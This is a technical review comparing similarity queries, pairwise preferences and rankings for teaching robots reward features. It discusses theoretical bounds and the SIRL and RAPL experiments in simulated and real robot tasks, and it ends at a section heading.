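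Neither the order nor the gaps determine a map of features, because an encoder can reproduce every ranking by storing only the score. In the coffee example, today's score was closeness to the table plus twice the clearance from the laptop. A trajectory with closeness 1.0 and clearance 0.5 scores 2.0, and so does one with closeness 0 and clearance 1.0. An encoder that stored only the score would represent them identically, so it would not help on a day when steam makes height above the table important.

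### How many triplets it takes

A set of n trajectories yields n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 questions of the form "is B or C more like A?", or 485,100 for 100 trajectories. Many are redundant because the answers all come from the same low-dimensional map.

*Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) proves that the number of answers needed to determine all the others must grow at least as fast as d × n × log n, where n is the number of items and d is the number of dimensions. The argument builds the map one item at a time. Once k items are in place, ranking them by distance from a new item can give roughly k^(2d) orders. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so identifying the right order takes a number of answers proportional to d log k. Adding this up over all n items gives the bound.

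For 100 trajectories and six features, d × n × log₂ n is about 4,000. The bound omits a constant factor, so this figure is only a rough guide. At 15 seconds per question, roughly the pace of Bonnardel and colleagues' students, 4,000 questions would take nearly 17 hours.

Jamieson and Nowak conjecture that well-chosen questions can match the bound. Their procedure asks only the questions whose answers it can't infer from earlier ones. In simulations with up to 30 items and three dimensions, it asked far fewer questions than ordinary sorting. Choosing questions at random is much less efficient, because a random selection is likely to miss the few questions needed to settle the last uncertain comparisons. To determine the answer to every triplet, the number of random questions must grow with n³, which means asking almost all of them.

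Allowing some wrong predictions greatly reduces the number of triplets needed. Jain and colleagues proved that a number of random, noisy triplets proportional to d × n × log n is enough to predict new answers well on average. This is compatible with Jamieson and Nowak's result, which allows no wrong predictions. The extra prediction error falls with the square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes about four times as many answers.

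These bounds apply to questions with a reference item. An odd-one-out response gives the answers to two such questions, so it can reduce the number of questions needed, but only by a constant factor.

The bounds also treat the position of each trajectory as a separate unknown. If the designer already has a list of features and only needs their weights, the number of unknowns depends on the number of features, not the number of trajectories. *Learning Low-Dimensional Metrics* (2017) analyses this easier problem and shows that mapping items with unknown positions is a version of it. A visual encoder falls between the two cases, since it applies one rule to all images but has to learn the features as well as their weights.

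### A preference as a triplet with a hidden reference

The ideal-point model, which the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed in 1950, links the two kinds of question. In this model, each person has an ideal item on the map and prefers whichever of two items is closer to it. Someone who prefers A to B is in effect judging that A is more like the ideal than B is. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, describe a preference as a triplet comparison with an unknown reference.

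If the map is already known, preferences can locate the ideal. Each preference between two items places the ideal on one side of the boundary halfway between them, and further preferences narrow the region where it can lie. Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that, once the items fill a region of the map, a complete ranking determines the ideal exactly.

The known map also limits which rankings are possible. *Active Ranking Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Jamieson and Nowak, 2011) showed that the number of possible rankings of n items grows like n^(2d), and that slightly more than d log n well-chosen comparisons identify a ranking on average. Ten trajectories can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, but only 916 of these are possible on a map with two features. A full ranking of the ten therefore provides at most 9.8 bits instead of 21.8.

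The designer of a robot usually doesn't know how much each feature matters, so the distances on the map are unknown too. The papers on this problem measure distance with a Mahalanobis metric, which gives each feature a weight and each pair of features a further weight for their interaction. For height and laptop distance, the squared distance between two trajectories is

m₁ × (height difference)² + m₂ × (laptop difference)² + 2m₁₂ × (height difference) × (laptop difference)

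With d features, the metric has d(d + 1)/2 weights. The answer to a triplet query with a visible reference depends only on these weights. A preference also depends on the d coordinates of the ideal point.

### When rankings can recover a metric

In *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, Xu and Davenport (2020) gave the first method for finding one person's metric and ideal together. They proved that the ideal is identifiable only if every direction on the map affects the person's preferences. If a user ignores brightness, their answers can't reveal an ideal brightness, but the robot doesn't need one. The metric is identifiable only up to scale.

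In tests on simulated users with 100 items and up to ten features, the errors in the estimates of both the ideal and the metric fell rapidly as the number of comparisons rose from 10 to 500. In a test on 88 ranked applicants to a PhD programme, the method identified more than 90% of the top 22 using less than a fifth of the possible comparisons.

In a second admissions dataset, Xu and Davenport compared 100 applicants who had received fellowships, ordinary admission or rejection. The model's ideal applicant scored 162.5 out of 170 on a quantitative test, although a perfect score would presumably have been better. They explain that many rejected applicants had higher test scores than some fellowship winners, because admissions also depended on criteria missing from the data. When the list of features is incomplete, the model can attribute the effect of a missing feature to one that is present.

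In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) calculated how many comparisons the problem requires, and how many fewer each user must answer when several share a metric. They first considered idealised users who report exactly how much closer one item is to their ideal than another. A single user of this kind must supply at least one answer for every unknown, which means d(d + 1)/2 for the metric and d for the ideal. Users with different ideals but the same metric can divide the metric's share of the answers among themselves. The table applies these formulas to a small problem, a medium one, and one the size of the largest embeddings Dennler and colleagues used.

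| Features | Weights in the metric | Answers from a single user | Average answers from each of 100 users | Different items needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 2.03 | 6 |
| 10 | 55 | 65 | 10.55 | 66 |
| 128 | 8,256 | 8,384 | 210.56 | 8,385 |

Real users only say which item they prefer and sometimes make mistakes, so they have to answer more questions. Canal and colleagues proved that the number of answers needed still grows in the same way, at about d + d²/K from each of K users. If only r of the d dimensions matter, the number needed from each user can fall to a constant multiple of r. This helps with large embeddings, which may have far fewer important features than dimensions.

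Sharing a metric across users does not help if each user answers too few questions. Wang and colleagues proved that, for almost any set of items, d or fewer comparisons per user give no information about the metric, even if infinitely many users give exact answers. Each new user adds d unknowns, the coordinates of their ideal. With only d answers per user, the designer can assume any metric and still find an ideal for each user that fits all their answers. Yes-or-no answers contain less information than exact ones, so the result applies to them too.

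Longer rankings can get past this limit, but each added trajectory supplies only one more independent comparison. In a ranking of five, the four preferences between neighbouring trajectories imply the other six. A user with ten features in mind would have to rank at least 12 trajectories to supply 11 independent comparisons.

Unlike rankings, triplets with a visible reference don't require a minimum number of answers from each user. If everyone shares the same metric, a new user adds no unknowns, so even one answer from each of many people can help determine the metric. This is the clearest mathematical advantage of similarity queries over rankings for learning features.

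Wang and colleagues found a way around the limit for items that fall into groups, where each group varies in only a few directions on the map. For example, the trajectories in one group might differ only in height, and those in another only in laptop distance. Users who compare items within a group that varies in r directions need only r + 1 comparisons each. The designer learns a metric for each group and then combines the metrics. To capture interactions between features, some groups must vary several features together. In a simulation with ten features and 80 groups, each varying in one direction, two comparisons per user were enough for good results. Accuracy dropped as the items fit their groups less closely. To build such groups for a robot, however, the designer must already know the features and be able to vary them separately.

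Arias-Castro and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, rankings by many people can determine a map of both the people and the items. They add that this is known to be difficult in practice and that their proof doesn't provide a method. Rankings can therefore teach features in principle, but the result depends on people with varied ideals, and one user ranking trajectories for one task provides only a single ideal.

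The positive results also depend on the shape of the reward. The ideal-point model assumes that a feature can have too little or too much of something, such as a height that is best at 0.3. The reward functions in the coffee example are weighted sums, which always favour more of a feature or always favour less. For a weighted sum, the difference between two scores is

R(A) − R(B) = w₁ × (height difference) + w₂ × (laptop difference)

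The metric does not appear in this formula, so no number of preferences can determine it. Preferences can determine only the weights w₁ and w₂ for the current task, and a feature with zero weight in that task does not affect the answers. A designer could find out which features ever matter by collecting rankings for many tasks with different weights, but each task would need its own set.

### A metric for preference is not a metric for similarity

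A metric recovered from preferences may not match the one people use to judge similarity. Canal and colleagues analysed the preferences of 48 people among 37 colours. They described each colour by its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Colour scientists designed this coordinate system so that equal distances look like equal differences in colour.

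The standard metric predicted people's preference choices markedly worse than a metric learned from those choices, which suggests that people don't judge preference by the distances the standard metric measures. The learned metric put most of its weight on lightness, so two colours with very different hues can be close in preference.

A preference metric suits a robot with one task, while a similarity metric keeps distinctions that later tasks may need. But the similarity metric may also keep distinctions that never affect any task, such as the colour of the robot's arm.

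### Where the assumptions fail

Xu and Davenport, like Canal and colleagues, assume that each item's features are fixed and known before the questions begin. Morteza (2023), in *Representer Theorems for Metric and Preference Learning*, extends the theory to non-linear features, even infinitely many of them. He proves that the search for a metric, and for an ideal if there is one, then reduces to a problem whose size depends on the number of judged items. But the designer must still choose the family of features in advance. A deep encoder learns its features during training, so the list of unknowns in these counts no longer applies, and the theorems don't cover how the encoder will represent new images.

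Even if the answers contain enough information, training may not find the right map. Jamieson and Nowak note that the search for a map with a fixed number of dimensions can get stuck in a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. They restarted the search several times to reduce this risk. Training a deep encoder can get stuck in the same way.

There may be no map that fits all of a real person's answers. *Estimation of perceptual scales using ordinal embedding* (2019) notes that some sets of dissimilarities don't fit any map with the chosen number of dimensions. This happens when a user judges one trio by height and another by speed. More answers then improve the best approximate map but can't make it fit exactly.

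People may not share a metric. In the colour study, one metric for everyone predicted slightly better than individual metrics when each person had answered fewer than 20 questions. With many more answers per person, the individual metrics appeared to predict better. A single user's metric may also differ between tasks. The designer could treat each task as a separate user with its own ideal, but only if the weights in the metric stay the same from task to task. These weights can change. For example, the importance of the mug's distance from the laptop is different when the mug holds only an espresso.

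The bounds for noisy answers also assume that errors are independent. A user who misunderstands the question or gets bored makes related errors, which don't cancel out as the number of answers grows. Jamieson and Nowak cite research in which people found long series of triplet questions extremely tedious, and suggest the tedium could cause mistakes.

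## Simulated teachers with known features: similarity against preference

The theorems show what a set of answers could determine, but not whether a neural network trained on those answers will learn it. Researchers can check this with a simulated teacher, which can also answer thousands of questions. In 2023, Bobu and colleagues used simulated teachers to compare pairwise preferences with their similarity-query method, similarity-based implicit representation learning (SIRL).

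*Aligning Robot Representations with Humans* (Bobu, 2023) contrasts SIRL with methods that teach a robot one feature at a time, for example by guiding its arm by hand. SIRL learns all the features together, so the person doesn't have to name or separate them.

### How SIRL turns answers into an embedding

SIRL works in six steps:

1. Draw three trajectories at random from a large pool and ask the teacher which two are most alike.
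2. Pass each trajectory through the encoder to get an embedding of six numbers.
3. Measure the squared distance between each pair of embeddings.
4. Compute the triplet loss with one of the two chosen trajectories as the anchor, compute it again with the other as the anchor, and add the results.
5. Adjust the encoder to lower this total, going through the full set of answers 3,000 times.
6. Freeze the encoder, so that nothing can change it any more, and train a separate reward network on its embeddings using pairwise preferences from a particular user.

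A similarity query has no fixed anchor, and using only one of the two similar items as the anchor in step 4 could miss an error. Suppose the teacher pairs A with B and leaves out C. The squared distances between the embeddings are 1.0 for A and B, 2.0 for A and C, and 0.6 for B and C, and the margin α is 0.5. With A as the anchor, the loss is max(1.0 − 2.0 + 0.5, 0) = 0, so the encoder appears to agree with the teacher. With B as the anchor, the loss is max(1.0 − 0.6 + 0.5, 0) = 0.9, because the encoder has placed B closer to C than to A. Dennler and colleagues later used the same two-part loss for triplets in which the anchor and the positive were interchangeable.

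The margin α rules out a useless solution in which the encoder gives every trajectory the same embedding. If α were zero, this solution would have zero loss on every answer. With a positive α, its loss is 2α per answer, and the encoder can only reduce that loss by spreading the embeddings out.

The reward network in step 6 learns from the Bradley–Terry model. It can combine the six numbers in complicated ways, but it can't recover anything the encoder has discarded.

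### Two test worlds without a camera

GridRobot is a 5-by-5 grid containing two obstacles and a laptop. Each trajectory passes through nine squares from one corner to the opposite one, and the robot finishes at one of seven angles. The encoder receives 19 numbers: the two coordinates of each square on the trajectory and the final angle. The simulated teacher uses four features, which are the distances to the three objects and the absolute value of the angle. If the robot moves only along rows and columns, there are at most 70 routes from a given corner and at most 490 combinations of route and angle.

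JacoRobot is a simulated seven-jointed arm at a table with a laptop and a person. Each trajectory has 21 states, and each state has 97 numbers giving the positions and orientations of the joints and objects, which makes 2,037 inputs. Bobu and colleagues built the pool of trajectories from 10,000 random start-goal pairs. They computed the shortest path for each pair and bent it smoothly at up to three random points.

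The teacher's four features in JacoRobot are:

- the height of the robot's hand above the table;
- how upright the hand is, which matters when it carries a cup;
- the horizontal distance from the hand to the laptop, so that passing high above the laptop still counts as close;
- the horizontal distance from the hand to the person, adjusted so that passing in front of the person counts as closer than passing to the side.

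In both worlds, the encoder receives exact positions and angles rather than images. It still has to learn which combinations of 2,037 numbers matter, and it can learn spurious features, such as an elbow position that happens to correlate with a low hand. But it doesn't have to locate the laptop in an image or handle changes in lighting. The experiments therefore test whether the answers identify the right features, not whether a visual encoder could learn them from pixels.

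### Equal numbers of questions

Bobu and colleagues compared SIRL with four other ways of pre-training an encoder, which means preparing it before it is used with a new user. All the encoders were the same size.

- **One-person preferences:** the encoder learns from pairwise preferences by an ideal user who gives all four features equal weight.
- **Many-person preferences:** 10 or 50 simulated people with different rewards share the first layers of a network, and each has a separate set of final layers.
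- **Autoencoder:** the encoder learns to rebuild the trajectory from its embedding, without any answers from a teacher. Bobu and colleagues used a variational autoencoder, which also keeps the embeddings evenly spread.
- **Random network:** the encoder keeps its random starting values.

They also tested a version of SIRL that began with autoencoder training.

Each method that used a teacher received the same number of answers, from 100 to 1,000. The many-person methods divided these answers equally among the simulated people.

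| Total answers | From one person | From each of 10 people | From each of 50 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| 500 | 500 | 50 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |

### The two measures

Feature prediction error tests whether an embedding contains the true features in an easily usable form. Bobu and colleagues froze each encoder and fitted a linear regression that predicted the four features from the embedding's six numbers. They fitted it on 80% of a set of trajectories and measured the mean squared error on the rest. If a trajectory's true values are 0.5, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.4 and the regression predicts 0.6, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, the error for that trajectory is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0.0125.

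A low error shows that an embedding is close to complete and simple, two of the four requirements for a good robot representation. It doesn't show that the embedding is minimal, because an embedding of six numbers can hold four features and still have room for two spurious ones.

Test preference accuracy measures how useful the embedding is for learning what new users want. Bobu and colleagues chose 20 new reward functions at random, each a weighted sum of the four features. For each, they trained a reward network on 10 to 190 pairwise preferences, then measured how often it correctly predicted the user's choice between two new trajectories, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

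Neither measure involves a robot acting on the learned reward. In Tien and colleagues' feeding task, the robot often failed even though its learned reward predicted held-out preferences very accurately. High accuracy in SIRL's tests could occur alongside the same problem, because the test trajectories come from the same pool as the training trajectories.

### Results by budget

SIRL had the lowest feature prediction error in both worlds. In GridRobot, preferences from 10 people gave a better embedding than preferences from one person or from 50, and the 50-person embedding was worse than the random one.

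The accuracy results depended on the number of answers in JacoRobot but hardly at all in GridRobot.

| Answers used in pre-training | GridRobot accuracy | JacoRobot accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Each method does about as well as it does with 1,000 | SIRL performs at random; SIRL with autoencoder training only matches the autoencoder; preference methods stay close to the random network |
| 500 | Little change | Both versions of SIRL start to overtake the other methods |
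| 1,000 | Both versions of SIRL are ahead of every other method; autoencoder training helps | Both versions of SIRL are ahead of every other method; autoencoder training hurts |

SIRL fails with 100 answers because they provide too little information to train such a large encoder. The first layer of the JacoRobot encoder alone has about 2.1 million adjustable weights, and 100 similarity answers contain at most 158 bits of information about at most 300 trajectories. Bobu and colleagues attribute SIRL's random performance here to the frozen encoder, since later preferences can't correct a bad embedding. A designer who expects only 100 answers about a complex robot would therefore gain nothing from SIRL in this form.

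Autoencoder training is risky for the same reason. It gave SIRL a useful starting point in GridRobot, which has few inputs. In JacoRobot, the autoencoder itself performed very poorly, which Bobu and colleagues attribute to the large number of correlated inputs. SIRL did better there when trained from scratch.

### Why a random network beat preference pre-training

Bobu and colleagues were surprised that the random network often beat networks pre-trained on preferences. Every method except SIRL worked better when the new user's preferences could also change the encoder, so they left those encoders unfrozen. The random network was therefore trained before it was tested, and was in effect direct reward prediction from scratch, using only the new user's 10 to 190 preferences. The result means that pre-training on other people's preferences was often worse than not pre-training.

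Their explanation is that preference pre-training picks up features that correlate with the training answers but don't cause them, and that a wrong start is harder to correct than a random one. Tien and colleagues' experiments make this plausible, since their networks learned spurious features even from large sets of preferences. But those experiments covered one task at a time and did not test whether the errors carry over to new users.

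A simpler explanation for the one-person method is also possible without spurious features. As in the coffee example, an encoder can reproduce one user's choices by storing only the score, which for the ideal user is the plain sum of the features. Pre-training can then encode a high trajectory close to the laptop and a low one far from it identically, although a new user may need the robot to tell them apart.

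Using several people should solve this problem. If their rewards are weighted sums of four features, exact scores from four people with suitably different weights are enough to recover all four features. Ten people provide more than enough variety in principle, and using 50 mainly divides the same number of answers among more people. This fits the GridRobot result, in which 10 people worked better than either one or 50.

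### Whether the preference methods had enough data

Later experiments support the idea that the 50-person method had too few answers. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) tested preference pre-training with one, 10, 25 and 50 simulated people, again using a Jaco arm. With 100 answers in total, the one-person and 10-person versions usually did best. With 300, the 10-person and 25-person versions did best in most test worlds. The best number of people therefore rises with the total number of answers, and a designer has to guess it in advance. Similarity queries avoid that choice because their answers don't depend on anyone's reward.

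Twelve answers per person were enough to make the 25-person version one of the best performers, while SIRL's 50-person version had 20 per person at its largest budget. But Forsey-Smerek and colleagues used single robot states described by 23 numbers and only three features, a much easier problem than JacoRobot. They did not test similarity queries. They compared preferences with questions in which a person is given a feature and chooses which of two states respects it better. These questions reduced the number of later preferences needed for the same accuracy to about a tenth, but they only work if the designer already has a list of features.

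Work on language models gives a more serious reason to doubt that preferences are a poor source of shared features. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, prove a bound on how far a model's error on the collected answers can differ from its error on the whole population. With m people giving n answers each, the main part of the bound is proportional to the square root of

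W / (m × n) + B / m

W is the variation in the model's error within one person's answers, and B is the variation between people. If the total number of answers is fixed, the first term stays the same and the second falls as more people take part, so the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a different person. This implies that 50 people should do better than 10, but in GridRobot 10 did better.

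The two results are compatible because the bound compares error on the sample with error on the population, and both can be high. The bound doesn't guarantee that the network will find good features, and two answers give very little information about how one person weighs four features. Adding people can help only when there is enough data to learn the features.

Barreto and colleagues trained a language model on 60,829 pairs of written responses, about 60 times SIRL's largest budget. Their simulated raters liked or disliked each of 13 features of a text, such as its length. The model had no access to those features and learned its own from the preferences, with a separate set of weights for each rater. Accuracy on 500 new simulated users improved as the number of raters rose. The model could predict about 70% of a new user's choices after ten answers from that user, and it adapted well after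 30.

Barreto and colleagues also trained features without distinguishing between the raters. Adapting those features to new users worked no better than a model that treated everyone alike, much as SIRL's one-person method failed to carry over. Preferences can therefore teach shared features when data is plentiful and training accounts for who gave each answer. SIRL's simulations show an advantage for similarity queries with several hundred to a thousand answers, but they don't show that it would last with 60,000. The smaller range matters in robotics because few users will answer more queries than that.

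### The advantage built into the simulated teacher

SIRL's simulated teacher computes the four feature values of each trajectory and picks the two trajectories with the closest values. The test rewards are weighted sums of the same four features, and feature prediction error measures how well the embedding recovers them. The teacher, the loss and the test therefore fit each other by design. An encoder that output the four features, scaled up enough to satisfy the margin, would agree with every similarity answer that was not a tie and have a feature prediction error of zero.

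The preference teacher is also idealised, because its scores depend only on the true features. But each preference reduces those features to one total, while each similarity answer compares all of them at once. The simulation thus assumes that people judge similarity by everything that could matter in a later task, and by nothing else. This is the main claim in favour of similarity queries, and a simulated teacher built to follow it can't provide evidence for it.

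A real user could violate the assumption in several ways. Someone watching the arm may attend to its height and its distance from the laptop but not to how close it passes to the person. Training would then not push the encoder to keep that third feature, and freezing the encoder would make the loss permanent. Another user may pair trajectories because they curve the same way, and the encoder would keep the curve even though it affects no reward. If a user gives height far more weight than anything else, their answers would provide little information about the other three features.

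Simulation could test each of these cases by removing a feature from the similarity teacher, adding an irrelevant one or changing the weights. Bobu and colleagues' additional experiments varied only the autoencoder training and the freezing. Their study with ten people found a much smaller benefit than the simulations did. This would be expected if real judgements fit the assumption less well, although they also blame the difficulty of viewing the trajectories on a screen.

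The similarity teacher is also too consistent, because it picks the closest pair correctly even when two pairs are almost equally close. In Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' preference questions, by contrast, the teacher calls two states equivalent if their scores differ by 0.01 or less, and sometimes makes mistakes when they differ by more. At a difference of 0.1, it picks the better state 88% of the time.

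### Pairs, rankings and the number of tasks

SIRL's preference methods used only pairwise preferences. A similarity query shows three trajectories and a pairwise preference shows two, so the same number of questions did not mean equal effort or information. Ranking three trajectories would have required viewing as many trajectories as a similarity query and, by the earlier count, could have provided one more bit per answer than that query.

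Rankings would probably have helped the 50-person method most, since it had the fewest answers per person. They would have helped the one-person method less, because a longer ranking by the same user still reflects the same total score. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) later trained encoders on pairwise preferences and on ranking-derived triplets, but both kinds of data came from preferences. SIRL's results support similarity queries over pairwise preferences but do not establish how similarity queries compare with longer rankings.

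The comparison also suits a robot that will learn many tasks. Bobu and colleagues averaged accuracy over 20 rewards and did not include the pre-training answers in the query count for any one reward. For a robot with a single task, the natural alternative to 1,000 similarity queries is 1,000 more preferences about that task. SIRL's tests use at most 190 preferences per reward, so they don't cover that case.

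Whether similarity queries reduce the teacher's total work depends on how many preferences they save on each task. Suppose a good embedding lets the robot learn each new task from 50 preferences instead of 150. The savings would then offset the 1,000 similarity answers after 10 tasks, counting queries, or after 15, counting trajectories watched. In a world as simple as GridRobot, where 100 similarity answers did about as well as 1,000, the same savings per task would offset those 100 answers within two tasks.

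## Simulated rankings used to train image encoders

Bobu and colleagues did not test SIRL on camera images. In 2023, Tian and colleagues worked with images using Representation-Aligned Preference-based Learning (RAPL), which learns from rankings of three videos. A simulated teacher supplied the rankings. Tests on real robots, with rankings from people, followed in 2024.

### From a ranking to a trained encoder

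RAPL starts with ResNet-18, a widely used image network already trained to recognise objects using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Tian and colleagues replaced its final layer, which classifies the object in the picture, with a new layer that outputs an embedding of 32 numbers. Training changes only this new layer. The layer takes 512 numbers per image as input, so it has about 16,400 adjustable weights, far fewer than SIRL's JacoRobot encoder.

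A layer this small can only reweight and mix the features ResNet-18 already extracts from an image. If those features leave out something the user cares about, no ranking can recover it. Research on odd-one-out judgements gives some reason for optimism, because a similar reweighting closed much of the gap between image networks' judgements and people's.

Training works in five steps:

1. Draw three videos at random, and have the simulated user rank them by the true reward.
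2. Take the top-ranked video as the anchor, and infer that the second is nearer to it than the third is.
3. Pass the frames of all three videos through the encoder.
4. Measure the distance d between two videos by optimal transport, which matches the frames of one to the frames of the other at the lowest total cost.
5. Adjust the last layer to make the ranking-derived triplets as probable as possible.

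The probability in step 5 is

P(second is nearer to first than third is) = exp(−d(first, second)) / (exp(−d(first, second)) + exp(−d(first, third)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with negative distances in place of scores. Raising this probability pulls the second video towards the first and pushes the third away, as the triplet loss does, but the pushing doesn't stop at a margin.

Tian and colleagues then freeze the encoder and build a reward from ten expert demonstrations. They compare each video of the robot with the closest demonstration, again by optimal transport, and give a higher reward the better the frames match. The robot learns by trial and error to increase this reward.

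RAPL needs the demonstrations to show which end of a ranking is good, because ranking-derived triplets don't. Suppose an encoder stores only each video's score, and three videos score 3, 2 and 1. In the triplet, the video scoring 2 is closer to the one scoring 3 than the one scoring 1 is. A user with the opposite taste would reverse the ranking, and in the new triplet the video scoring 2 would be closer to the one scoring 1 than the one scoring 3 is. The same encoder satisfies both triplets, so they don't distinguish the two users' preferences.

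### How the conversion can go wrong

The coffee example with trajectories A, B and C showed that a triplet derived from a ranking can contradict the user's sense of similarity. A second constructed example shows how such triplets affect the encoder during training. In this example, today's score is the distance from the laptop minus the height.

| Trajectory | Height | Laptop distance | Score today |
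|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.7 |
| E | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.3 |
| F | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.2 |

The user ranks the trajectories in the order D, E, F, so the triplet derived from this ranking places E closer to D than F is. In the features, however, D is 0.63 from E and 0.35 from F. The same user would pair D with F if asked which two trajectories are most alike.

If d is the ordinary distance between features, an encoder that stored exactly these two features would give the ranking-derived triplet a probability of 43%. Training would therefore change an encoder that was already correct. It could, for example, satisfy the triplet by stretching height by a factor of about 3.6 relative to laptop distance, although the user weights the two equally.

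That solution fails on other rankings. Three more trajectories, with height and laptop distance of (0.10, 0.80), (0.70, 1.00) and (0.35, 0.55), have the same scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. Their triplet requires laptop distance to be stretched relative to height, so no stretching of the two features can satisfy both triplets. An encoder that stores only the score satisfies both. It also satisfies every other triplet derived from this reward, because the score gap between first and second is always smaller than the gap between first and third. Training on more rankings for one task therefore favours an encoder that collapses the features into that task's score.

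Collapsing both features into a single score helps a robot that has only one task. Suppose D is the expert demonstration and the reward is closeness to D. If the encoder keeps both features, F gets a higher reward than E because it is nearer to D, although the user prefers E. If the encoder stores only the score, E is 0.4 from D and F is 0.5, so E correctly gets the higher reward. This encoder also discards the tablecloth, the lighting and everything else that doesn't affect the score.

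The same collapse does harm when the task changes, because a frozen encoder that stores only the original task's score can't distinguish trajectories that score the same on that task but differently on the new one. RAPL's user could train a new encoder for each task, but each would need a new set of rankings.

Tian and colleagues want the encoder to agree with the person about which videos are alike. To train it, they collect rankings based on what they call a preference-based notion of similarity. The rankings serve that goal only if videos that are about equally good also look alike to the person. With 150 rankings and 32 numbers per image, the encoder is unlikely to discard everything except how good a video is. But Tian and colleagues tested each encoder on the task it had learned from, so their results don't show how much other information it kept.

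### Success in simulation

The first tests used X-Magical, a simple two-dimensional world in which a robot pushes objects to a goal. The simulated user wanted the robot and the object to stay out of a forbidden zone in the avoiding task, and wanted two objects pushed together instead of one at a time in the grouping task. Robots trained with RAPL succeeded about 80% of the time at avoiding and 60% at grouping, close to the results with the true reward. Direct reward prediction was also competitive in this world.

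Tian and colleagues also tested a version of the grouping task in which the user cared only about getting the objects to the goal. RAPL, trained on 150 rankings, matched the final success rate of an encoder trained on 500 demonstrations to track progress. So using rankings to capture a user's finer preferences did not reduce success when only progress mattered.

The harder tests used a simulated Franka arm, a common research robot, at a table. One task repeated the grouping problem in three dimensions. The other, the clutter task, had two rectangular blocks and four cubes, coloured red, green or the same blue as the goal area. The user wanted the two blocks pushed to the goal together and the cubes left where they were. Colour was irrelevant. The arm had to grasp one block and use it to push the other, because the gripper could not push a block steadily.

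| Task | Success with RAPL | Success with any baseline | Correlation with true reward, RAPL | Correlation with true reward, direct reward prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping | About 70% | About 10% at most | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Clutter | About 65% | About 10% at most | 0.61 | 0.26 |

RAPL again did about as well as the true reward. The correlations measure how consistently the learned reward rises and falls in the same order as the true reward during a video, averaged over 100 videos, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A correlation of 0.59, though far from perfect, was enough to train a robot that performed well, while 0.38 was not. Moderate differences in how well a reward fits can evidently lead to very large differences in behaviour.

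RAPL also worked with few rankings. In Tian and colleagues' 2024 paper, its success rate in the grouping task was about 70% with 150 rankings, 65% with 100, 58% with 50 and 45% with 25. Twenty-five rankings of three videos contain at most 65 bits of information. SIRL performed at chance level in JacoRobot with 100 similarity answers, but this doesn't show that rankings are more informative than similarity queries, because RAPL trained far fewer weights, had ten demonstrations and only had to learn one task.

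Two features of the set-up made the tests easier than a real home would be. Tian and colleagues chose the pool of videos so that the true rewards were spread evenly from low to high, which a designer can't do before knowing the reward. They also gave the robot's controller the exact positions of the arm and the objects, so only the reward depended on images. This makes the comparison between rewards cleaner, but the tests don't show how well a controller that relies on the camera would do.

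The learned features also carried over to other robots. Tian and colleagues trained the encoder on videos of the Franka arm, then used it to compute rewards for a Kuka arm, which looks different. Success was again comparable to that with the true reward, while the baselines almost never succeeded. In X-Magical, an encoder trained on videos of a short stick pushing two objects led to about 80% success with a longer stick, compared with 60% with the short one. The longer stick keeps objects together better, and the reward let it use that advantage.

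### What differed between RAPL and its baselines

All the methods that used answers received the same 150 rankings, so the question itself can't explain RAPL's lead.

| Method | Rankings used | What the last layer learns from | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPL | 150 | Ranking-derived triplets | Closeness to ten demonstrations |
| Direct reward prediction | The same 150 | The preferences themselves | The network's own score |
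| Unmodified ResNet-18 | None | Nothing | Closeness to ten demonstrations |

The unmodified network used the same kind of reward as RAPL, but in the grouping task its reward had a correlation of −0.09 with the true reward. Training on the rankings raised the correlation to 0.59 and the success rate from at most 10% to about 70%. Other ready-made encoders did no better with demonstrations alone, including one trained on 500 demonstrations of the task. Rankings can therefore teach an image encoder useful features, at least for the task they describe.

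The comparison with direct reward prediction is harder to interpret because RAPL both turned the rankings into triplets and used ten demonstrations that direct reward prediction never received. The demonstrations may account for part of the gain. In the avoiding task, RAPL reached 70% success after 10 rounds of training, while training with the true reward took 100. The true reward can't have had worse features, so RAPL's speed probably came from comparing every frame with an expert's.

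A cleaner test would give both methods the demonstrations. For example, direct reward prediction could treat each demonstration as preferred to every other video. Alternatively, RAPL's demonstration-based reward could use an encoder trained directly on the preferences. If that encoder did as well as RAPL's, converting the preferences to triplets would not have helped.

Doubling the number of rankings for direct reward prediction to 300 improved the robot's performance slightly. Tian and colleagues report that RAPL still outperformed this version by 75%, using half as many rankings. They think the improvement suggests that direct reward prediction could work with enough rankings, but they didn't establish how many it would need.

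### What the encoders attended to

Tian and colleagues also mapped which parts of the image contributed most to each embedding. With 150 rankings, direct reward prediction relied heavily on the robot's arm and the background. With 300, it relied slightly more on the objects but still mostly on the arm. RAPL's encoder, trained on 150 rankings, relied mainly on the objects, the point of contact and the goal area. This could explain the results with the Kuka arm, since an encoder that relies on one robot's arm has little useful information when the arm changes.

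The maps show which part of an image an encoder draws on, but a map centred on a red block looks the same whether the encoder uses the block's colour, shape or position. The success rates in the clutter task are better evidence that RAPL learned to distinguish the blocks by shape.

A further check ruled out poor training of the robot as the cause of direct reward prediction's failure. The robot's score on the learned reward rose to a high level within 350 rounds, while its true success stayed near zero. It had learned to pursue the reward it was given, but that reward was wrong. This is goal misgeneralization, which *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* distinguishes from a failure to learn any purposeful behaviour.

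### How preferences teach spurious features

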